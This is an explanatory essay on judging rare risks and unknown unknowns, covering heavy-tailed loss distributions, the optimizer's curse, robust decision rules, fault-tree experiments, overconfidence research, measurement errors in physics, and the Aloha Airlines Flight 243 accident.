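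### Thin and heavy tails

Many estimates of a rare event's probability come from extending a curve fitted to common events. The far end of the curve, which covers extreme outcomes, is called its tail. In a thin-tailed distribution, such as the normal bell curve, probability falls faster and faster as outcomes become more extreme. In a heavy-tailed distribution, it falls much more slowly.

In August 2007, Goldman Sachs announced that one of its hedge funds had lost 27 percent of its value since the start of the year. The bank's chief financial officer, David Viniar, said it had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* (Dowd, Cotter and colleagues, 2008) calculates how rare such days would be if daily losses followed a normal curve. The table, which assumes 250 trading days a year, shows some of the paper's figures beside the same calculation for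 two heavy-tailed curves. These are Student's *t* distributions with four and three degrees of freedom, scaled to have the same standard deviation as the normal curve.

| Loss of at least | Normal curve | *t*, four degrees | *t*, three degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | once in 44 days | once in 42 days | once in 49 days |
| 3 | 741 days | 151 days | 144 days |
| 5 | 13,932 years | 3.8 years | 2.5 years |
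| 25 | 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years | 2,100 years | 295 years |

The three curves give almost the same probability for losses of two standard deviations. For losses of 25 standard deviations, the heavier-tailed of the other two curves gives a probability more than 10¹³² times that of the normal curve. Someone who judged a model by how well it predicted ordinary trading days could easily miss this difference.

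A bad model explains the losses better than bad luck does. The table shows that a heavy tail can move the decimal point in the estimated chance of a 25-standard-deviation day by more than 130 places, so that such a day is expected once in 295 years. Dowd and colleagues suggest that the bankers were either incredibly unlucky or incompetent. They dismiss heavy tails as a defence, but they consider a shift of only a hundred places, which would still leave the losses practically impossible. If a risk manager had given the heaviest curve even one chance in a million of being right, that possibility would have contributed about 10¹²⁶ times as much to the estimated chance of such a day as the normal curve did.

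Heavy tails don't explain why the losses came several days in a row. If days were independent, two such losses on consecutive days would still be extremely unlikely under any of the three curves. *Critical Market Crashes* examines the 14 largest uninterrupted falls in the Dow Jones share index during the twentieth century and finds that nine lasted at least four days. In the worst, in October 1987, the index fell 30.7 percent in four days, with a 22.6 percent fall on the last day. This suggests that the independence found on most trading days can disappear in a crash.

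Checking ordinary data more carefully solves part of the problem. In 1,000 trading days, the normal curve predicts one or two losses of three standard deviations, while the heavy-tailed curves predict about seven, so a few years of data would be strong evidence against the normal curve. But those data would hardly help in choosing among the heavy-tailed curves, whose estimates of the chance of a loss that could ruin a fund differ by a factor of seven.

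### Choosing by one's own estimates

People usually estimate risks and benefits to choose between options, and choosing introduces a further error. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes an analyst comparing three options that are all truly worth zero. Each estimate is right on average but has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one. If the analyst picks the option with the highest estimate, its estimated value will average 0.85. With ten options, the average rises to 1.54.

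Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that choosing this way never leads to underestimating the chosen option on average:

1. Compare the chosen option with the one that is truly best. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high, and its true value is no higher.
2. So the analyst overestimates the chosen option by at least as much as the truly best one.
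3. The analyst's error about the truly best option is zero on average, so the average overestimate of the chosen option is zero or more.

The same thing happens when people choose the option that looks safest. Suppose engineers compare ten designs that each have a one in 1,000 chance of failing per year, and their estimates are typically too high or too low by a factor of ten. The design with the lowest estimate will usually appear to have a chance of about one in 35,000. Choosing the lowest estimate tends to select a design whose risk they have underestimated, and checking it against the same estimates won't reveal the error.

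The effect is smaller when the options differ in true value, because the analyst is then more likely to choose the best one. With true values of −1, 0 and 1, the analyst overestimates the chosen option by 0.54 on average. The original paper understated this figure as 0.22 because of an error in the simulation. Smith and Winkler corrected it in 2007 after a consultant noticed the discrepancy, and their main conclusion still held.

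Choosing between plans doesn't worsen an error that all their estimates share. If every plan for developing an oil field relies on the same estimate of how much oil is there, a mistake in that estimate makes all the plans look better or worse together. The home insurer's missing mechanism may cause a shared error too. If it makes every business plan look too safe by the same amount, comparing the plans won't reveal it.

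Smith and Winkler recommend correcting the estimates before choosing, by combining each one with what the analyst expected beforehand. Suppose options of this type have true values that vary around zero with variance *τ*², and the estimates have errors with variance *σ*². If both follow normal curves, the corrected estimate is

raw estimate × *τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²).

When the variances are equal, the analyst should halve every estimate. The correction can also change which option looks best. If *τ* is 5, an estimate of 10 with an error of 10 shrinks to 2, while an estimate of 8 with an error of 1 shrinks only to about 7.7. The second option now ranks higher because the analyst knows more about it.

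This removes the curse if the analyst has the right values for *τ* and *σ*. Ben-Haim asks where those values would come from. An analyst who underestimates the size of their own errors will correct too little and still be disappointed.

### Acting on a model one distrusts

An agent that can't estimate how likely its model is to be wrong can still look for actions that would have tolerable results if the model were wrong. Control engineers began doing this in the mid-1970s, after policies designed on the assumption that the model was correct sometimes performed much worse than they should have. Hansen and Sargent (2001) brought the engineers' methods into economics in *Acknowledging Misspecification in Macroeconomic Theory*.

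The agent starts with one model, *q*, that it regards as an approximation. It then imagines an opponent who chooses the model *p* under which the agent's plan does worst, but who has to pay a penalty for moving away from *q*. In its simplest form, the value of a plan *f* is

V(*f*) = min over *p* of { E_p[*u*(*f*)] + *λ* × KL(*p*‖*q*) }.

Here E_p[*u*(*f*)] is the plan's average payoff if *p* is true, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is larger the more *p* differs from *q*. The number *λ* sets the price of moving away from *q*, so a lower *λ* means that the agent trusts its model less. If *λ* is infinite, the agent simply trusts *q*. The agent doesn't have to search through every rival model, because the minimum always equals

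−*λ* log E_q[e^(−*u*(*f*)/*λ*)].

Suppose an insurer gains 1 in a quiet year and loses 100 in a ruinous one, and its model puts the chance of a ruinous year at one in 10,000. It could buy reinsurance and gain 0.5 in either kind of year.

| *λ* | Value without reinsurance | Chance of ruin in the opponent's model | Chance of 50 quiet years under that model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 0.99 | 0.01% | 99.5% |
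| 20 | 0.69 | 1.5% | 46% |
| 17 | 0.37 | 3.7% | 15% |
| 10 | −11.3 | 71% | almost zero |

The insurer buys reinsurance when *λ* is 17 but not when it is 20. Hansen and Sargent suggest choosing the penalty based on how easily the available data could distinguish the opponent's model from the agent's own. After 50 quiet years, this test would rule out a *λ* of 10, because a firm with a 71 percent yearly chance of ruin would not have lasted that long. But it wouldn't clearly rule out either 17 or 20, so it doesn't settle whether to buy reinsurance.

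In an example about setting interest rates, Hansen and Sargent show that the cautious, "robust" rules do worse than the ordinary rule if the model is right, and better if it is wrong in the ways the robust rules allow for.

*Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to an agent with several models, such as a government choosing a climate policy. The opponent may start from whichever of these models is worst for the plan, then move away from it at a penalty. The paper calls the extra models the opponent can reach a "protective belt" around the ones the agent takes seriously. If *λ* is infinite, the belt disappears, and the agent prepares for the worst of its own models but not for the possibility that all of them are wrong.

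More recent work applies these rules to other problems. *Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (2026) uses them to estimate unknown quantities. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* applies them to people who repeatedly interact and see only part of what the others do. It finds that better feedback reduces the number of outcomes in which people can get stuck, but making them more averse to uncertainty has no consistent effect. An agent that distrusts its model may therefore gain more from seeing more of the results of its actions than from becoming more cautious.

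### How much caution is useful

*Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification* (Hansen and Marinacci, 2016) describes a dilemma for all such rules. An agent that knew exactly what was wrong with its model would fix it, but one that allows for too many possible faults may get little guidance from the analysis about what to do.

In the formula, as *λ* approaches zero, a plan's value approaches the worst payoff that has any probability in the model. Without reinsurance, that payoff is −100. If the model gives any probability to the reinsurer collapsing in the same year as the insurer's ruinous loss, the plan with reinsurance is also worth −100, and the rule no longer ranks one plan above the other.

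The flawed-argument formula invites a similar objection. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses the worry, known as Pascal's mugging, that if tiny probabilities matter, people could argue against almost anything by claiming that it might cause a big enough disaster. Ord and colleagues consider someone who is afraid to drop a pencil in case it destroys the world. They answer that with no plausible mechanism either way, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel. This answer works for pencils, but it helps less when there is a speculative mechanism on one side, as with colliders, and someone has to decide how seriously to take it.

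In *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty*, the economist Christopher Sims objects to the worst-case approach. He regards its rules as useful shortcuts, not as improvements on Savage's theory of rational choice. An insurer with a *λ* of 17 evaluates going without reinsurance as if the chance of ruin were 3.7 percent, then adds a bonus for how far-fetched that figure is. A follower of Savage would say the insurer should decide how likely ruin is and act on that. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* reports an argument by Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler that when neither data nor symmetry supports a particular probability, it may be more rational to admit this than to pick one for the sake of coherence. But the insurer still has to pick a *λ*, and its record supports a range of values.

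The rival models also come from inside the agent's framework. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues take the agent's set of models as given, and the usual penalty is infinite for any rival that assigns positive probability to something the agent's model rules out. If the home insurer's model gives ruin zero probability, the opponent can't choose a model in which ruin is possible. Going without reinsurance is then worth 1 for every value of *λ*, so the insurer will never pay for protection, however little it trusts its model.

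Other penalties can stay finite, but the agent must still have ruin on its list of outcomes, though it doesn't need to know the cause. An insurer that gave "ruin from something we haven't thought of" even one chance in 10,000 would have the figures in the table, and with a *λ* of 17 it would buy reinsurance. The reinsurance would protect it from the missing mechanism only if the contract covered losses from causes nobody had named.

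## Experiments and track records on human self-assessment

An insurer that sets money aside for losses from causes it hasn't listed has to judge how much its list leaves out. Psychologists can test how well people make such judgments by removing items from a list, because they then know exactly what is missing.

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein ran the best-known test in *Fault Trees* (1978). A fault tree is a diagram that traces a failure back to its possible causes. Engineers use fault trees to estimate the risk of accidents at places like nuclear plants. The one in the study covered the reasons a car might fail to start. It had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism) and a seventh called "all other problems". The researchers asked people to imagine 100 trips delayed by at least a minute and to say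 how many delays each branch would cause. They also warned participants that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility.

One group of college students saw the full tree, and two other groups saw trees with three of the six branches missing. The experimenters then repeated part of the study with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the average answers, shown here as percentages of all delays. A dash marks a branch that the group didn't see.

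| Branch | Students, full tree (93 people) | Students, first pruned tree (29) | Students, second pruned tree (26) | Mechanics, full tree (13) | Mechanics, first pruned tree (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | – | 41.0 | 48.3 |
| Starting system | 19.5 | – | 35.7 | 10.8 | – |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | – | 9.6 | 22.9 |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | – | 34.3 | 24.8 | – |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | – | 5.1 | 7.3 |
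| Mischief | 5.1 | – | 7.3 | 2.5 | – |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 | 6.0 | 21.5 |
| "All other" if the missing share had moved there | | 46.8 | 61.1 | | 44.1 |

Students who could see the three branches missing from the first pruned tree attributed 39 percent of delays to them. For students given the pruned tree, "all other problems" should therefore have been 39 points higher, but it was only about 6 points higher. They spread the rest over the remaining branches. With the second pruned tree, about 15 of 53 points moved to "all other problems".

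Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as the students, but the mechanics did somewhat better, moving about 41 percent of the missing share compared with the students' 16 percent. With only 29 mechanics, the difference could be chance. However, a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still adjusted too little.

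A second experiment by the same team replicated the result. It also found that people who saw a pruned tree thought a car was less likely to fail to start for any reason. If insurers respond the same way, leaving a mechanism off their list will distort the shares they give to the others and also lower their estimate of the total risk.

Nobody involved in the experiment knew how often each fault really delays a car, so the standard was the estimates of people who saw the full tree, who may also have underestimated "all other problems". The missing branches were also familiar. Most drivers have heard of a faulty starter motor and could have thought of one with a little effort, so missing it was a failure of attention rather than unawareness in the strict sense. People seem unlikely to do better with causes they have never heard of, but an experiment that removes only familiar faults can't test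 that.

### Why the missing share doesn't move

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. The first is availability, in which people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. The second is ambiguity. If the tree has no branch for the starting system, people may count a car that only clicks when the driver turns the key as a battery problem. The third is credibility, since people may assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important.

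The last two explanations describe fairly reasonable responses to an odd questionnaire. Someone who files a fault under a neighbouring branch hasn't forgotten it, and trusting an expert's diagram is usually sensible. Russo and Kolzow varied how believable the cover story was, and separately measured which causes people could think of and how they sorted them. They concluded that biased availability is a broad threat to estimates of likelihood and that ambiguity can add to it. So the original figures probably overstate how much people forget, but forgetting does explain part of the effect.

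Slovic and colleagues describe the same habit outside the laboratory. The geographer Robert Kates found in 1962 that managers on flood plains treated the largest flood they had recently experienced as roughly the largest they needed to worry about.

### Being sure and being right

People are also too sure of answers they have considered. In one experiment reported by Slovic and colleagues, 66 people judged which of two causes of death was more common and gave odds that they were right. They were fairly well calibrated at odds up to about three to one. But when they gave odds of 100 to one, they were right only 73 percent of the time. At odds of a million to one or more, they were right 90 percent of the time, which would justify odds of nine to one. Thirty percent of them gave odds above 50 to one to the false claim that homicide kills more Americans than suicide.

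Another group first heard a 20-minute lecture on probability, odds and calibration. They gave extreme odds less often, but only 83 percent of their answers at 50 to one or higher were correct.

The researchers also asked people to bet on their odds. For every answer given odds of 50 to one or higher, the experimenter drew a chip from a bag of 100 white chips and two red ones. The participant paid a dollar for each wrong answer and received a dollar for each red chip. Someone who was right 83 percent of the time would lose about 15 cents per answer on average, even if their odds were perfectly coherent. Most people were eager to play, and the experimenters gave the money back.

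When people give a range that should have a 98 percent chance of containing some unknown number, the number falls outside it 20 to 50 percent of the time instead of 2 percent. Experts make the same mistake. In a 1976 study, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed, and each gave a range with a 50 percent chance of containing the answer. All seven ranges missed. If the engineers had been calibrated and their errors independent, all seven would miss once in 128 tries. But they were all judging the same embankment, probably with similar methods, so their misses are closer to one piece of evidence than to seven.

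### Whether ability helps

In *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), Justin Kruger and David Dunning tested Cornell University students on humour, grammar and logic and asked them how they ranked against other students. Those in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but put themselves at the 62nd. The best students ranked themselves too low. Kruger and Dunning argued that people who lack a skill also lack what they need to notice their mistakes, since recognising a grammatical sentence takes the same knowledge as writing one.

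Critics replied that low scorers could overestimate themselves the most even if they were no worse at judging themselves. The bottom quarter on any test averages about the 12th percentile by definition. If nobody knows how they did, and everyone guesses the 65th percentile because people tend to think they are a bit better than average, the bottom quarter will overestimate themselves by about 52 points and the top quarter will underestimate themselves by about 22, although all are equally ignorant. Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller made an argument of this kind in 2002. In 2020, Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski analyzed intelligence scores from 929 people with methods that avoid this problem, and found no significant sign that low scorers were worse at judging themselves.

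In 2021, Rachel Jansen, Anna Rafferty and Thomas Griffiths repeated two of Kruger and Dunning's original studies on a larger scale and compared several statistical models of the results. The critics' explanation reproduced the main pattern, but the model fitted better if low performers were also worse at telling whether an answer was right. Kruger and Dunning's last experiment also supports this, because weak students became better at spotting their wrong answers after a short training in logic. The famous graph is therefore much weaker evidence than most people think, but a smaller version of the claim is probably true, at least for some skills.

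The critics' explanation isn't reassuring either. It can account for a large apparent effect only if self-ratings correlate weakly with performance, which would mean that skilled people also know little about their rank.

In 2002, Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross found that people consider others more prone to bias than themselves, and named this tendency the bias blind spot. In *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot* (2012), Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich tested whether cognitive ability reduces it. They described well-known reasoning errors to students, such as letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate, and asked how likely the students and their peers were to make them. The students thought themselves less prone to most of the errors than their peers. Those with higher cognitive ability had a blind spot at least as large as the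 others', and if anything slightly larger.

A bright student who claims to be less biased than average might be right, in which case the claim would not be a blind spot. West and his colleagues checked this by giving the students problems that elicit the errors. Students who did not claim to be less biased than others did no better on these problems than students who did. Being humble about one's reasoning, or knowing that it may be biased, therefore doesn't seem to help much in avoiding the bias.

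Everyday experience can support this kind of self-regard. Slovic and colleagues point out that most people believe they are better-than-average drivers, and that even a driver who speeds and tailgates makes trip after trip without an accident. The insurer's actuaries are in a similar position after 50 years without a catastrophe.

### Asking people what they have missed

Since people forget what isn't on the list, one remedy is to make them think about it. Daniel Walters, Philip Fernbach, Craig Fox and Steven Sloman tried this in *Known Unknowns* (2017). In their first study, people answered trivia questions with two possible answers, wrote down their thoughts, and gave the probability that they were right. Those who thought more about what they didn't know were less overconfident. In two further studies, the researchers told some people to list what they didn't know before stating their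 confidence. This reduced overconfidence substantially, and by more than the standard advice to consider why the other answer might be correct. It lowered confidence only on subjects where people had been too confident.

This is good evidence for a technique that takes little effort. But the things people listed were, in the title's phrase, known unknowns. Someone wondering which of two cities is larger can list the populations as unknown. The insurer's actuaries could not list the missing mechanism.

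In another remedy, which the psychologist Gary Klein calls a premortem, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and explains why. In a 2007 article in *Harvard Business Review*, Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30 percent better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes, and managers have repeated the figure ever since. It comes from a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, which doesn't support a claim that strong. They found that people gave more reasons for an event when they treated it as certain, and that whether the event was set in the past or the future made little difference. The researchers counted the reasons and sorted them by type, but did not test whether the reasons were correct.

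Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem in 2010. They asked 178 people to evaluate a university's plan for a flu epidemic by different methods. Imagining that the plan had failed lowered confidence in it more than listing either its strengths and weaknesses or its weaknesses alone did. But nobody carried out the plan, so the study couldn't show whether the lower confidence was more accurate. A technique that made people doubt every plan equally would also have lowered confidence. The premortem may well help, and it takes an hour, but there is little evidence that it finds real threats.

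Engineers and managers have many similar tools. In *Looking in the right places to identify “unknown unknowns” in projects*, Browning lists eleven, including checklists from past projects, independent reviews, and rewards for people who bring bad news, but he offers no trial of them. He argues that many surprises were knowable because someone on the project already knew about them, so rewarding the messenger is an obvious thing to try. One reader objected that after an event it is easy to mistake what happened for what people could have foreseen. Browning replied that some of the facts were known at the time but never reached the decision-maker.

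Changing the question can also help. The psychologist Jon Baron, quoted in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), says the research he knows generally suggests that no mathematical correction for overly narrow ranges works consistently, but that some psychological methods might help a lot. In one paper he mentions, Uriel Haran, Don Moore and Carey Morewedge divide the whole scale into intervals and ask people to give each one a probability. The resulting ranges contain the truth more often than ranges people state directly. As with the full fault tree, people do better when someone else has laid out the possibilities.

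### Error ranges in physics

Laboratory tasks are artificial, and a student answering trivia questions has little reason to be careful. Physicists who measure a fundamental constant take great care and publish an error range that they can later compare with better measurements. These records show how large errors are in real work but seldom what caused them. An experimenter who removes branches from a fault tree knows what caused the errors but has to invent the task.

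Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, found that the uncertainties reported for historical measurements and recommended values consistently understated the actual errors, much as psychologists had found in the laboratory. One of their measures was the surprise index, the percentage of true values that fall outside a 98 percent range, which should be about 2. Youden (1961), in *Systematic errors in physical constants*, had already complained that when two laboratories measured the same constant, their results almost always differed by a large multiple of their estimated errors.

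Physicists later found the reason for some of these errors. Robert Millikan's 1912 measurement of the electron's charge was off by 0.6 percent, or three of his standard deviations, because he had relied on a faulty value for the viscosity of air. Henrion and Fischhoff describe another discrepancy that nobody had explained when they wrote. Six measurements of a quantity in particle physics before 1973 agreed reasonably well, but later ones differed from their average by about seven standard deviations.

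Measurements of the speed of light show how agreement can mislead. Anders Sandberg's *Scientific progress goes zig-zag* (2016) reproduces Henrion and Fischhoff's graph of measurements from 1875 to 1958, in which the values shift by far more than their error bars. From the mid-1930s to the early 1940s, they clustered about 17 kilometres per second below today's figure. In 1941 the physicist Raymond Birge recommended a value with an error of 4 kilometres per second and wrote that, after a hectic history, it had finally settled into a fairly satisfactory steady state. Some physicists proposed that the speed of light was changing. Sandberg suggests that such clusters can form when people look for mistakes in unexpected results but stop looking when a result matches what they expected. The surviving mistakes then tend to favour the accepted value.

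A few famous errors could be bad luck or selective memory. *Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) avoids that problem by analysing 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. Bailey paired measurements of the same quantity and divided the gap between them by their combined standard error. If scientists judged their errors correctly and the errors followed a normal curve, the results should match the first row of this table.

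| Measurements | Differ by more than 2 standard errors | Differ by more than 5 | Standard errors needed to cover 95% of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal curve | 4.6% | 0.00006% | 2.0 |
| Medical research | 18% | 2.0% | 3.5 |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% | 3.7 |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% | 4.0 |
| Fundamental constants | 22% | 7.8% | 7.2 |
| Laboratories given the same thing to measure | 35% | 12% | 9.0 |

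In medicine and physics, measurements disagree by more than two standard errors about four times as often as they should, which is a moderate problem, but they disagree by more than five tens of thousands of times too often. Measurements of physical constants do worse than those in ordinary particle physics despite their importance, although much of the difference comes from Newton's gravitational constant, which is notoriously hard to measure.

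Bailey also compared different kinds of work at six leading national laboratories. Their errors came much closer to a normal curve when they measured physical standards such as length and mass, but the tails were as heavy as everyone else's when they measured things like the amount of mercury in salmon. A good record at one task evidently doesn't guarantee a good record at another, even in the same institution.

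He gives an example of an unknown unknown that physicists did find. During the first five years of the Large Electron Positron collider near Geneva, they measured the mass of a particle called the Z boson without knowing that local trains were affecting the result. Electric current leaked from the railway into the ground and through the collider's vacuum pipe, slightly changing the magnetic field. Better monitoring revealed unexplained variations in the field, which the physicists eventually traced to the trains. If the effect had been constant, there would have been no variation for the monitoring to detect.

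These figures may understate the errors, because measurements that share a mistake agree with each other. Bailey found that physics results published close together in time agree more than those published far apart. But scientists don't treat a single result as final. Particle physicists require five standard errors before they announce a discovery, a convention they adopted after false alarms. They have in effect learned how far to distrust their own error estimates, at least for errors of a size they have often seen.

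### Putting a number on unknown errors

*Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics* (Hatfield, 2022) compares two ways to include unknown errors in an estimate from the start when several independent methods have measured the same thing. The first, which William Press proposed in 1996, allows each measurement to be either good or completely worthless. The second, from a 2018 paper by José Luis Bernal and John Peacock, assumes that every measurement is useful but may be shifted by an unknown amount, and that its stated uncertainty may be too small.

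In Hatfield's simplest case, one method gives −1 and another gives 1, each with a standard error of 0.5. The usual calculation combines them into an estimate of 0 with a standard error of 0.35, and puts the chance that the truth is more than 3 away from zero at about 2 in 10¹⁷. A calculation in the spirit of Press's method could assume that the truth lies anywhere from −10 to 10, that each measurement has an even chance of being good, and that a bad one could have produced any value in that range. The probability that both are good then falls to about 6 percent, because good measurements would rarely disagree this much, and the chance that the truth is more than 3 away from zero rises to about 22 percent.

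In Hatfield's three main case studies, both methods typically doubled the uncertainty of the central estimate and raised the probability of extreme values by many orders of magnitude. The two methods' estimates of those probabilities usually differed by a factor of around ten. Hatfield finds this comforting, given how hard such small probabilities are to estimate, and the difference is far smaller than an error of a factor of billions.

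But the answer depends on how much one trusted the measurements beforehand. If each had a 95 percent chance of being good instead of 50 percent, the 22 percent in the example would drop to about 0.6 percent. Both methods also detect hidden errors mainly through disagreement between measurements. In 1941 several measurements of the speed of light agreed closely, so the methods would have given little reason to widen the range. Hatfield acknowledges that both can fail if the measurements share an error nobody knows about.

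### Where calibration is good

Some people do judge their own reliability well. American weather forecasters have given the public probabilities of rain since the 1960s, and Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found in 1977 that the frequency of rain closely matched the stated probabilities. By Dawid's theorem, any coherent forecaster would be certain of achieving such a match in the long run, but these forecasters also have a record showing that they achieved it.

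Forecasters of political events can judge their own accuracy fairly well. Don Moore and colleagues (2017) analysed a three-year tournament in which thousands of people predicted hundreds of events around the world. Confidence exceeded accuracy by about 3 percentage points, and training and teamwork reduced the gap to about 1 point. Finance executives did far worse. Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey (2013) studied ten years of executives' forecasts for the American stock market. The ranges that the executives gave with 80 percent confidence contained the actual return only 36 percent of the time.

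Strigini (1996), in *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits*, gives conditions that help explain such differences. To become expert at a kind of judgment, a person needs to see many cases, find out the right answers, and have evidence that bears on those answers. Weather forecasters have all three, and learn within a day whether it rained. A finance executive learns the market's annual return only once a year, and that return is very hard to predict.

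The successful forecasters also work from a complete list of outcomes. It will either rain tomorrow or not, and a forecaster who has never heard of some atmospheric process can still learn from experience how often a 30 percent forecast comes true. In tournaments, the organisers write the questions and the possible answers. Neither record measures how well these forecasters would notice that an important question was missing.

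Judgments about catastrophe meet Strigini's conditions poorly. He considers an engineer who says from experience that a computer system will fail less than once in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. To have learned this from experience, the engineer would need to have seen several similar systems convincingly demonstrate such a rate. An expert's judgment that a fault tree is complete has the same weakness, because it depends on recognising the kinds of omission the expert has seen before. Strigini admits that he relies mostly on research with a pessimistic view of human judgment. He still thinks experts are fairly good at finding familiar kinds of error. When safety requirements are extreme, he thinks it makes more sense to trust an expert who says a system will fall short than one who says it will meet them, because the first has probably seen systems fail.

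## What inquiries into disasters show

Strigini's engineer has almost no failures to learn from. When a failure does happen, investigators may spend years working out what broke and what people had believed beforehand. Their reports contain real cases in which an organisation passed its own checks, or explained away a bad result, before a catastrophe.

### Aloha Airlines Flight 243

On April 28, 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 had levelled off at 24,000 feet when 18 feet of its upper fuselage tore away. The wind swept a flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, to her death. The pilots landed on Maui, and the other 94 people on board survived. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the accident, blamed the airline's maintenance. In *Anatomy of a Disaster*, the sociologist John Downer (2010) instead uses the accident to argue that some failures are unavoidable even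 when engineers do their jobs well.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, explains in *Boeing 737-200* how the failure developed. On early 737s, Boeing joined skin panels by overlapping them about three inches, gluing them and adding three rows of rivets. The designers intended the glue to carry the load from cabin pressure. Workers had to keep the glue at dry-ice temperature until shortly before use. If it gathered condensation or began to cure too early, the bond was weak or didn't form at all. Moisture could then get between the panels and corrode them, which pushed them further apart.

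Once the glue failed, the rivets carried the load. The tapered holes for the rivet heads cut through the outer panel and left a sharp edge, where stress concentrated. As repeated flights pressurised the cabin, small cracks grew from many neighbouring holes. Engineers call this multiple site damage. It is dangerous because cracks too small to notice can suddenly join into one long crack.

Boeing's designers had planned for some cracks. They divided the skin into panels 10 inches square, bordered by metal strips called tear straps. A crack that reached a strap was supposed to turn, so that the skin would flap open around a single panel and let the air out safely. The design allowed for ruptures of up to 40 inches, because the designers thought the worst damage would come from a broken engine blade.

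They tested both parts of this plan. To check the straps, they drove two 15-inch blades into a pressurised section of fuselage, and the skin flapped open as predicted. To check for fatigue, they pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage section 150,000 times, twice the design goal of 75,000 flights, and found no major cracks. The Aloha plane had made 89,680 flights, which was more than the goal but only 60 percent of what the test section had survived.

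But the test section was new, had sound glue and stood in a dry laboratory, while the Aloha plane was 19 years old, had badly glued joints and flew in warm, salty air. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1989) concludes that the fatigue test produced no cracks probably because the bonds on the test section were good. The blade test cut a hole in undamaged skin, so it didn't show what happens when a whole row of rivet holes has already cracked. On Flight 243, cracks along one row probably joined so quickly that the straps, some of which may have come unglued, couldn't stop them.

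Like the car buyer's model, the engineers' belief in safe flapping also kept them from looking for evidence that might have exposed the mistake. When Boeing drew up extra inspections for its ageing planes, it left out the thin fuselage skin, reasoning that any serious crack would make the skin flap open and so be obvious.

### What people knew about the joints

Signs of trouble had been accumulating for 18 years. Operators reported corroded joints in 1970, and Boeing stopped using the design in 1972. In 1974 it told airlines to look for fatigue cracks in the old joints, although nobody had yet found any in service. Aloha reported the first in 1984. In 1987 Boeing advised airlines to inspect all the joints, but the FAA made inspection compulsory only for the pair most likely to crack according to its statistics. The fuselage probably failed at a different joint, and Aloha had already found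 a 7.5-inch crack at the same joint on another of its planes.

Aloha's inspectors also missed cracks they could have found. In its recommendations to the airline, the NTSB (1989) examined a joint that Aloha had inspected in November 1987. Investigators counted growth marks on five cracks and calculated that the cracks had been about 0.09 to 0.13 inches long at the time of that inspection. Aloha's equipment could reliably detect cracks longer than 0.08 inches. The inspection order required a close look at about 1,300 rivets. The inspector who found some of the cracks and the colleague who trained him had each received two hours of formal training in the technique.

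The airline had also scheduled its major inspections by hours flown, although fatigue in a pressurised fuselage depends mainly on the number of flights. Its interval of 15,000 hours was shorter than the 20,000 Boeing recommended, but Aloha's planes made about three flights an hour, twice the rate Boeing had assumed. The planes therefore made about 45,000 flights between major inspections, compared with 30,000 under Boeing's assumptions.

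The NTSB voted 4–1 to blame Aloha Airlines' maintenance for the accident, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Probers Blame Aloha Airline in Fatal Accident* (1989). The dissenter, Joseph Nall, wanted to spread responsibility across an industry that had been slow to deal with ageing planes. There was some support for his view, since the FAA received reports of cracks throughout the 737 fleet after the accident.

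Downer considers the engineers' beliefs reasonable, and writes that the fuselage performed as predicted in every test, including one on an old airframe. The NTSB, however, reports that Boeing's continuing fatigue tests on a rear fuselage section produced multiple site cracking in October 1987, six months before the accident. The belief that inspectors would find such cracks before they joined may have been well founded when Boeing designed the plane, but by 1988 there was good evidence against it.

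### False beliefs and unlucky combinations

Downer calls an accident epistemic if it happens because an engineering belief was false even though people had good reasons to hold it. He bases the idea on what philosophers call the problem of relevance. A test differs from the real world in countless ways, and engineers can control only the differences they think matter. They decide which ones matter by relying on a theory, often the one they used in the design. If that theory is wrong, an unsafe design can still pass the test.

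He contrasts such accidents with what the sociologist Charles Perrow called normal accidents in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. Perrow's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Moisture from a blocked filter tripped valves in the cooling system. The backup valves were closed, and a hanging tag hid the light that would have shown this. A relief valve also stuck, and its indicator gave a false reading. Each fault was unremarkable, but Perrow argued that such combinations are inevitable in systems that are complex, meaning their parts interact in unexpected ways, and tightly coupled, meaning trouble spreads before anyone can intervene.

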